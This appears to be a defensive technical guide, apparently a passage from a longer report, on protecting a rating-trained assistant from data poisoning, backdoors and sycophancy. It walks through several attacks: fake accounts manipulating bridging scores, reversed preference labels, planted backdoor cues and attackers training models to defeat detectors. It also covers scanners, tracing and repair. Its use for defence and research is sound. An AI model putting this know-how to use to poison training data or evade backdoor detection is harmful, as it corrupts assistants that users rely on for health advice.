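The brand beats the doctor on the ordinary average but loses on the bridging score. If 100 hostile accounts join the enthusiasts and approve of the brand, its bridging score rises by only half a point. If they pose as sceptics instead, it jumps to 72.5%, because they make up half of that camp. The 100 fake sceptics can also lower the doctor's score from 70% to 52.5% by voting against it.

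To pose as sceptics, the attackers first have to rate many other answers as sceptics would. X slows this down by requiring volunteers to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. These obstacles don't stop a patient attacker, and the smaller camp is always easier to infiltrate than the larger one.

The evidence on manipulation comes mostly from simulations. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that 5% to 20% of raters acting together could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing. Even without an attack, the method held back many helpful notes. Bridging therefore seems better at stopping one camp from promoting its own material than at stopping a small group from blocking someone else's. X publishes its ratings data, so outsiders can look for coordination, but they can't see who runs the accounts.

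The rule needs raters with long histories, which the assistant's occasional users don't have. It also assumes that agreement across camps is a sign of quality, which fails when both camps share a mistake. Its effect on minorities depends on what mainly divides the raters. The 100 sceptics get as much say as the 900 enthusiasts, but speakers of a minority language gain nothing if the main divide isn't language. Answers that matter to only one group score poorly. If 95% of vegans and 20% of other users approve of a vegan recipe, it scores 57.5%, although it may be exactly what the person asking wanted.

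### Splitting accounts among many models

Deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, gives a guarantee for a particular decision, unlike the methods so far. The company uses a fixed rule to assign each account to one of 101 groups and trains a separate model on each group's ratings. The 101 models then vote on every decision. An account's ratings reach only one model, so one hostile account can change at most one vote.

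Suppose 71 models prefer the answer that suggests seeing a doctor and 30 prefer the vitamin brand. If 20 of the accounts are hostile, they can have affected at most 20 models. Even if all 20 would otherwise have voted the other way, the doctor answer would still have won, 51 to 50. With 21 hostile accounts, it could have lost, 50 to 51. In general, a lead of g votes is safe from fewer than g/2 hostile accounts.

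This guarantee holds whatever the attackers know or write. The company doesn't have to find them, but it does have to split the data by account. If it split individual ratings at random, one account with 20 ratings could influence 20 models.

The vote can't guarantee that the doctor answer would survive an attack by 1,000 hostile accounts, though it might well survive. If the accounts were divided evenly, there would be about ten in every group, and even a unanimous vote of 101 models protects against only 50 hostile accounts. To guarantee protection against 1,000, the company would need a unanimous vote from at least 2,001 models, each learning from about five honest raters.

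Accuracy suffers because each model learns from so few people. With 101 groups, each group has about 99 honest raters. Training 101 full language models would also be very expensive. The company could instead train 101 versions of only the reward model, which is much smaller, and let them vote on which of two answers is better. The guarantee would then cover each comparison but not directly the assistant, because attackers could still change the outcome of close comparisons used in its training.

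This method also disadvantages small groups. If 300 raters write in a minority language, each of the 101 models trains on ratings from about three of them, which is probably too few to learn their tastes. All the models may then vote with the majority, and the company would receive a strong guarantee for an answer that doesn't suit those raters.

### Differential privacy

A technique for protecting people's privacy also limits their influence. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds enough randomness to a calculation that its result reveals very little about whether any one person took part. For every possible outcome,

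probability with the account ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The company chooses ε, and a smaller value gives a stronger limit. (This ε is unrelated to Huber's.) During training, the company limits how far each account can change the model in a single step, then adds random noise to hide the account's remaining influence. If the result barely depends on any one account, an attacker with one account can barely change it.

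The bound weakens quickly as the group grows because each account multiplies it by e^ε, which gives a factor of e^(kε) for k accounts. Suppose training without the attackers would produce a model that pushes the brand 1% of the time. With ε at 0.1, the bound gives these limits.

| Hostile accounts | Largest increase | Chance of a model that pushes the brand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | at most 1.1% |
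| 10 | 2.7 times | at most 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4 times | at most 7.4% |
| 50 | 148 times | no limit |

For 47 or more accounts, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. These limits describe the worst case, and a real attack of that size might achieve much less.

The company could reduce ε to 0.001, and 1,000 accounts could then multiply the chance by at most 2.7. But the standard method of counting votes this way adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At an ε of 0.1, that is 14 votes, which makes no difference to a vote of 7,000 to 3,000 but can easily reverse one of 7 to 3. At 0.001, it is about 1,400 votes, more than most subjects receive in a year. Developers of differentially private models often choose values between 1 and 10 to keep the models accurate. At a value of 1, five accounts are enough that the guarantee in this example no longer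 limits their influence.

The noise is the same size for every subject, so it reduces accuracy most on subjects with few ratings, such as small languages and rare illnesses. The limit on each account also reduces the influence of people whose ratings differ sharply from the model's predictions, because their ratings would otherwise change the model most.

The unit of protection also matters. Many descriptions of differential privacy use a single training example as the unit. If the company applied that version to individual ratings, an account with 50 ratings would count as a group of 50.

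### Preference tuning with reversed labels

The defences above are general, but Yang, Xu and Lai designed one specifically for tuning on comparisons with DPO. They first work out how much damage each comparison could do if someone had reversed its label. In their simplified model, this depends only on how different the two answers are, so the company can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. Their method, called trimming here, removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, where K is the number of reversed labels the company wants to withstand. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

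They tested it on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and reversed 48,000 of them (30%), which they describe as a severe stress test. They chose which labels to reverse at random, by largest possible effect, or with an attack aimed at a particular target. The table shows how far each trained model ended up from one trained on clean labels, where zero means identical behaviour. The anchored versions also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

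| Method | No attack | Random | Largest effect | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Anchored DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Anchored trimming | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming almost eliminated the damage from the attack it was designed for, but slightly increased the damage from the targeted attack. It removed only 42% of the labels that the targeted attack had reversed, along with many good comparisons. Anchoring provided most of the protection against the targeted attack, and trimming added a little.

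The last row shows that companies can make an attack's effect worse by treating attackers as noise. The correction, a version of Robust DPO, was by far the best method when the errors were random, but against the targeted attack it left the model nearly four times as far from the clean one as no correction did.

A method built for a different problem, changes in the population that supplies the data, did best against the targeted attack, at 0.103. It scored 0.096 even without an attack, so its results were stable, but it moved the model even when there was nothing to defend against. Trimming can do this too, but the table shows zero because Yang and colleagues set K to zero when there was no attack. When they prepared for 48,000 reversed labels and there were none, trimming moved the model by 0.018, and the softer version moved it by 0.007.

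Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on the size of the attack. In a further test on three smaller datasets, the researchers reversed between 5% and 30% of the labels. With 20% or 30% reversed, anchored trimming kept the model closer to the clean one than ordinary DPO did on all three datasets. With 5% reversed, it left the model farther away on all three. With 10% reversed, which is near the example assistant's hostile share, it was about equal to ordinary DPO on one dataset and worse on two. A company that expects an attack of that size could therefore do more harm by using this defence than by using ordinary DPO.

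Yang and colleagues used a very simple model built on fixed numerical summaries of each text, and their guarantees apply only to models of that kind. They measured how close the model was to the clean model, which isn't the same as how good its answers were, and they didn't test the effect on minorities. Anchoring probably works against minorities if the original model served them badly, since it makes every departure from that model harder.

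### Rewriting training examples

A contractor who writes example answers can do more damage than a user who only rates answers, so example answers need their own defence. One option is to have another language model rewrite them all before training. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) instruct the rewriting model to make each example safe and show it similar examples from a trusted collection. Rewriting may remove a planted cue or a harmful answer even if nobody has noticed it.

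They tested the method on four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with five known kinds of backdoor. Without a defence, the backdoors worked 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting with trusted examples cut this to 30.7%, and rewriting without them cut it to 40.2%. The best of the methods that act after training, which filters the model's words as it writes, cut it to 49.0%. Filtering did slightly better than rewriting on one of the four models. In a timed test, the whole process took about seven times as long with filtering as with no defence, while rewriting added 38.5% to the time.

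Halloran and Bhatt also tried poisoning without a cue, where the 2% of 5,000 examples that were malicious weakened the model's safety training in general. Training on the poisoned examples raised one Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting the examples before training limited the rise to 33.4%, a large improvement that still left the model far less safe than before.

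Rewriting seems to do little harm to a model's ordinary abilities. When the researchers trained the four models on a rewritten set of clean examples, the models' average scores on seven standard tests were at least as high as those of models trained on the original text. Those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether rewriting had removed dialect, humour or unusual but reasonable opinions. This is a real risk because the method pulls every example towards the trusted collection. If a community is missing from that collection, its way of writing could be lost from the training data.

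The method depends on that collection being clean and the rewriting model trustworthy. The five backdoors came from an existing set of attacks, and attackers who knew about the rewriting might write examples that survive it. Rewriting also does little against false ratings. If someone gives a thumbs-up to an answer that recommends the vitamin brand, rewriting the answer more politely leaves the approval in place.

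### Replacing ratings with checks

For some tasks, a program can score a model's answers without anyone's opinion. It can compare the answer to a sum with the known result, or run code against a set of tests. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training on such scores, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training favours those that beat the group's average. Sanderson and colleagues point out that when fixed rules supply the scores, this stage uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could reverse.

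The rules provide the protection, not GRPO, which developers can also use with a reward model trained on ratings. The protection also depends on the company running the whole process itself. Sanderson and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can poison GRPO when untrusted computers generate the answers. Someone who can change the questions, the answer key or the tests can do the same kind of damage, and earlier stages of training may still include poisoned data. If users supply the tests for their own code, the company is again training on outside judgements.

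Checks also cover only what a program can measure. The example company could compare any vitamin dose in an answer with the official upper limit, but it couldn't check whether the dose suits a user who is pregnant and hasn't said so. An assistant trained on that check alone might stop mentioning doses, much as Cursor's Composer learned to avoid risky edits. Many requests have no correct result. No program can establish who was to blame for a quarrel, whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere, or how long an answer should be.

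When the company checks answers for correctness, a correct answer gets full marks even if 99% of users dislike it, which protects a minority that happens to be right. But the company also decides what counts as correct. If an official dose limit comes from studies that included few older people, the check will still apply it to older users as strictly as to everyone else.

The company can use checks for doses, sums and code, and reserve ratings for tone and length. A group that got past the caps could then make the assistant chattier, but would find it much harder to change the doses the assistant recommends.

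## Testing the trained model and undoing damage

Suppose the example company has trained a new version of the assistant on its users' ratings. The company doesn't know that this version tells everyone who asks that a certain brand of vitamins is safe to take with blood pressure pills. Such questions come up in one conversation in 10,000. Even if approval of these answers fell from 70% to zero, overall approval would drop by only 0.007 percentage points. It might even rise, because people like to hear that something is safe. But the assistant has 7.6 million conversations a month, counting both daily and occasional users, so about 760 conversations a month would contain the dangerous answer.

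General benchmarks can miss such a change too. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors. Their average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models, though scores on one of the four, the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that stopped a model refusing harmful requests lowered that score, while those that made it hostile to a topic or person raised it. An unexplained improvement therefore deserves as much attention as a decline, but the company will notice either only if it has a clean model to compare against.

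### How many prompts it takes

If a topic appears in a share p of prompts, then

chance that n random prompts include it = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 random prompts (roughly 3/p) for a 95% chance that at least one touches the topic. If the assistant gives the dangerous answer only a fifth of the time, the company needs about 150,000 prompts for the same chance of seeing it, and someone still has to recognise the danger. A tester who asks 14 questions about vitamins and blood pressure pills has a 96% chance of seeing it.

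### Tests that share the ratings' bias

The evidence used for testing also has to be independent of the ratings used for training. Suppose the company runs a month-long A/B test, giving a tenth of users the new version and keeping another tenth on the old one, and compares thumbs ratings on vitamin answers. Each group produces about 100 ratings from hostile accounts, one per account, and about ten from honest users. If 30% of honest users approve of answers that push the brand and 70% approve of answers that suggest a doctor, the new version gets 94% approval and the old one 6%, even though honest users prefer the old version by more than two to one.

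A/B tests can fail in the same way without any attackers, as OpenAI's did when users liked GPT-4o's flattery. A reward model trained on the ratings is not an independent check on them. A random panel also stops being independent once the company has trained the model on its answers, so each release needs a newly sampled panel.

### A release procedure

The company can start by comparing the new version with the previous one topic by topic. It could sort users' questions into 1,000 topics and put 100 questions on each to both versions. A language model checked against human judgements could then mark brand names, dose advice and flattery in the 200,000 answers. A rise in brand recommendations from 5% to 25% on one topic would almost always stand out. If the company flags any difference large enough that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, it will flag about 50 topics even when nothing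 has changed. Repeating the test on those topics with new questions cuts the false alarms to two or three.

Smaller changes take more questions to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 430 answers per version on each topic, so testing two versions would take 860,000 answers for all 1,000 topics but only 43,000 for 50 of them. The company should choose topics with few honest ratings, topics where ratings rose suddenly, and topics where a wrong answer could injure someone.

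A list of topics and features won't cover a fault that nobody has thought of. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found such a fault by comparing OLMo 2, an openly published language model, before and after preference tuning. They put questions from real users to both versions and grouped the questions by how the answers had changed. Some changes were harmless, such as bold headings and longer replies to "Hello". But the tuned model had also begun to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 such requests it complied 7.6% of the time, while the earlier version almost never did. Standard safety tests missed the problem because they make harmful requests without extra instructions. No attacker was involved; another language model had graded the training answers, and in some pairs it had scored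 an answer that complied above one that refused.

Comparing versions shows what changed but not why. To find out whether user ratings caused the change, the company should train another version without them, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how to read the results, using made-up figures for the share of answers that recommend the brand.

| Previous version | New version | New version without ratings | Likely cause |
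|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 2% | The latest ratings |
| 2% | 12% | 12% | Another change, such as new example answers |
| 12% | 12% | 2% | Ratings from an earlier round |

In the last row, a comparison with only the previous version would show nothing wrong. To catch this, the version without ratings must start from a model that never learned from users, and its example answers can't include highly rated conversations. As in its poisoning tests, the company should train each version more than once, using a smaller model if necessary.

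The random panel then compares the old and new versions' answers to the same questions, shown in random order, without knowing which version wrote which. If 1,000 members judge ten pairs each, the company gets 100 judgements on each of 100 topics, with a margin of error of about 10 points per topic. That is precise enough to show that people prefer the old vitamin answers by 70 to 30. A pharmacist should check the medical answers, also without knowing which version wrote them.

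The company should release the new version to a small group only after that. If 1% of users get it, they will have about 76,000 conversations in a month, of which about eight will concern vitamins and blood pressure pills. A one-week trial would include about two of these, with a 17% chance of none. A small release is therefore good for finding common faults in real use, such as problems in very long conversations, but poor for finding rare ones. The group would also leave only about 100 ratings a month, so the company would learn more by having experts inspect a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this.

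Before the trial starts, the company should write down when it will withdraw the new version, since good results elsewhere make it tempting to explain a problem away. It might withdraw the version if the brand appears in more than 5% of answers about tiredness, or if a pharmacist finds two or more dangerous errors in 500 randomly chosen health answers. Limits like these produce false alarms. If the old version makes one dangerous error per 1,000 health answers, an equally good new version would fail the pharmacist's test about 9% of the time. The company should accept some unnecessary withdrawals, name who decides, and keep the old version ready to run.

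### Searching a model for backdoors

Ordinary questions don't contain a backdoor's cue, so researchers have tried to recover the cue from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that exploits models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and has it continue from there under 510 different settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and tries pieces of them as cues. A real cue tends to make the model's answers more predictable and very different from its usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and checks whether any of the best ten sharply changes the model's behaviour.

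The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It needs the model's files but no training data or retraining. On one family of Llama models, it found 83% of backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods.

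Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed cues, and a looser cue may be much harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Almost none of the 512 texts the model wrote freely came close to the cue. The Microsoft test models had learned their backdoors from example answers, so the scanner's success rate with poisoned ratings is unknown.

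A company that knows which behaviour it fears can try possible cues one by one. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to around 150 prompts, which takes some 3.6 million answers per model. The planted cue produced the unwanted behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 cases, and was among the top three in 17. The researchers had made the search easier by ensuring that the real cue was on the list. Some models also misbehaved whatever the researchers added. In one, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so a high score did little to distinguish the real cue from the others.

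Hughes and colleagues consider their stealthiest attack to be one that made the model negative whenever a particular person came up, without needing a special trigger word. The example company's attackers similarly want an assistant that promotes their brand whenever vitamins come up. Trying odd words won't reveal such a change, but the topic-by-topic comparison can.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a method that looks for a backdoor's cue using only the model's parameters. In a test on two small models, the method identified part of the cue for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had trained the model to defeat it. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

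### Tracing a fault to its source

Once the company finds a fault, it needs to know which training examples caused it. The best test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the fault disappears. But choosing which examples to remove is difficult in a large model because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains, training spreads each example's effect over a vast number of parameters.

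Xiao and Aranguri used the model's internal representations instead. For each of OLMo 2's 378,341 training comparisons, they subtracted the representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one to get the direction the comparison pushes the model. They did the same for harmful and harmless answers to 150 test requests, then ranked the comparisons by how closely the two directions matched. The table shows how often the retrained model complied with harmful requests after different changes to the data.

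| Change to the training data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random comparisons | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked comparisons | 2.9% |
| Reverse the labels of those 30,000 | 1.7% |
| Remove all comparisons from four suspect sources | 1.2% |

The sources were language models that had written the answers, and the researchers chose which four to remove using a variant of their ranking. Reversing labels lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, but removing the four sources did not cause a similar drop. A company that records where each example came from can try removing sources without deciding which individual examples are bad.

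Ranking all the comparisons cost about $30 with the cheapest method, $320 with a method based on how each comparison would change the parameters, and $500 with a language model as the judge. These prices don't include retraining. When the researchers removed only 3,000 comparisons, the cheapest method left harmful compliance at 5.1%, while the other two brought it below 4%. They tested one fault in one family of models, so the methods could rank differently for other faults or models.

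Tracing looks less reliable after reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model three times to respond to one invented word with another, rewarding some early answers that did so. Methods designed to find the responsible training steps did about four to five times better than chance. But in two of the three runs, ranking the steps by how much they changed the model, without considering the behaviour, did at least as well as the best of these methods. Results for individual answers varied between runs, and even between fresh sets of answers from the same model. The company should therefore confirm any such finding by retraining. In an earlier version of Nautiyal's experiment, removing the rewarded answers cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

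Some faults can't be traced to a small group of examples. Nautiyal cites other researchers' finding that sycophancy is so widespread in preference data that filtering it out would mean discarding much of the data. To reduce sycophancy, the company will probably have to give ratings less weight.

### Records to keep

Nautiyal couldn't analyse the original answers because the training logs had stored only hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the text. For each rating, the company should keep the account, the time, the question and answer, the model version that wrote the answer, and any web pages or notes the model had read. For each model, it should keep the exact version of the dataset, the training settings and the starting model.

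Suppose the company discovers in June that 1,000 hostile accounts began rating on 3 March. Its records show that version 7 of the assistant was the first to learn from those ratings and that version 8 started from version 7, so version 6 is the last clean one. The company can also use the records to find every example answer that versions 7 and 8 wrote. These answers may promote the brand even if no hostile account rated them, so training a new model on them could make it promote the brand too.

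At 5 kilobytes per conversation, the assistant's 10,990 monthly ratings take up only about 55 megabytes, so privacy is a bigger concern than storage. The company can replace names with codes, limit who sees the conversations, and delete them once it no longer uses any model trained on them.

### Four ways to repair a model

| Repair | What the company needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A saved model from before the attack | Loses later improvements |
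| Retraining without suspect data | A nearly complete list of the bad data, and a new training run | Missed data can bring the fault back |
| Further training on clean data | Enough clean examples | Often leaves targeted changes in place |
| Unlearning | A list of the bad data | Success depends on the attack |

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest way to undo the damage. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, and the example company could restore version 6 just as quickly. If the attackers had added ratings slowly for a year, the last clean version might be too old to use. The company also has to set the suspect ratings aside, or the next round of training will repeat the damage.

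Retraining removes the influence of bad data completely if all of it is left out. But *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that bad data left in the training set can put the backdoor into the new model. Suppose the company's tests showed that 300 hostile ratings are enough to promote the brand. If it finds 800 of the 1,000 hostile ratings, the remaining 200 may be too few to matter, but if it finds only 600, the remaining 400 can cause the same fault again. Dropping every vitamin rating since 3 March is safer because it doesn't depend on identifying the attackers, and it loses only about 100 honest ratings a month.

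Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, using a fraction of the computing that retraining takes. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, including further training on the clean data. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They tried several kinds of poison on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

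Further training worked fairly well against poison that lowered overall accuracy. Where the poison had done the most damage, further training raised the image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But it typically failed against targeted poison, even when overall accuracy was good, so a company that checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. Most of the methods also looked successful on a common test of unlearning, which checks whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data. The researchers found the poison's remaining influence with a more sensitive test. They had hidden random noise in the poisoned examples, and they checked whether the model still reacted to it.

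Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than clean ones do, so undoing their effect takes more training than the budget allows. They also move it in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the model's owner had identified the poisoned data, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. Schoepf and Foster's method is meant for cases where the list of poisoned data is incomplete. It lost 1.41% of accuracy on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier unlearning method, and removed the poison more effectively. Lin (2026) reports a more hopeful result for language models with a method called Locphylax. The method plants known cues so that the model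 represents the hidden backdoor in a similar way, then trains the model to answer normally. Backdoors then worked 4.41% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean data stayed within 0.5% of the original.

That result doesn't overturn the earlier one. Locphylax is designed to stop a cue from working, while Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether a model still showed any effect of the poison, including effects without a cue. At a success rate of 4.41%, an attacker who knows the cue would still succeed about once in 23 attempts. For a change that could injure someone, retraining or rollback is still the safer choice.

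Finding where a model stores a backdoor doesn't necessarily make it easier to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a cue. Turning off internal features that reliably signalled the cue rarely stopped the switch, while turning off certain others could. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of one type of component from their models, compliance with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 7%, but scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. With a backdoor that made answers negative, deleting 90% of a model sometimes made the backdoor work more often, even though the model's knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

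Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that users can submit data designed to make some unlearning methods very slow, then ask the company to delete it. The company should therefore measure how long its repair takes on hostile data before relying on it in an emergency.

A repaired model has to go through the same release procedure as any other new version, with new test questions on the topic where the fault appeared. The company should keep testing that topic in later releases, since further training can revive a backdoor that seemed gone, as it did in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.
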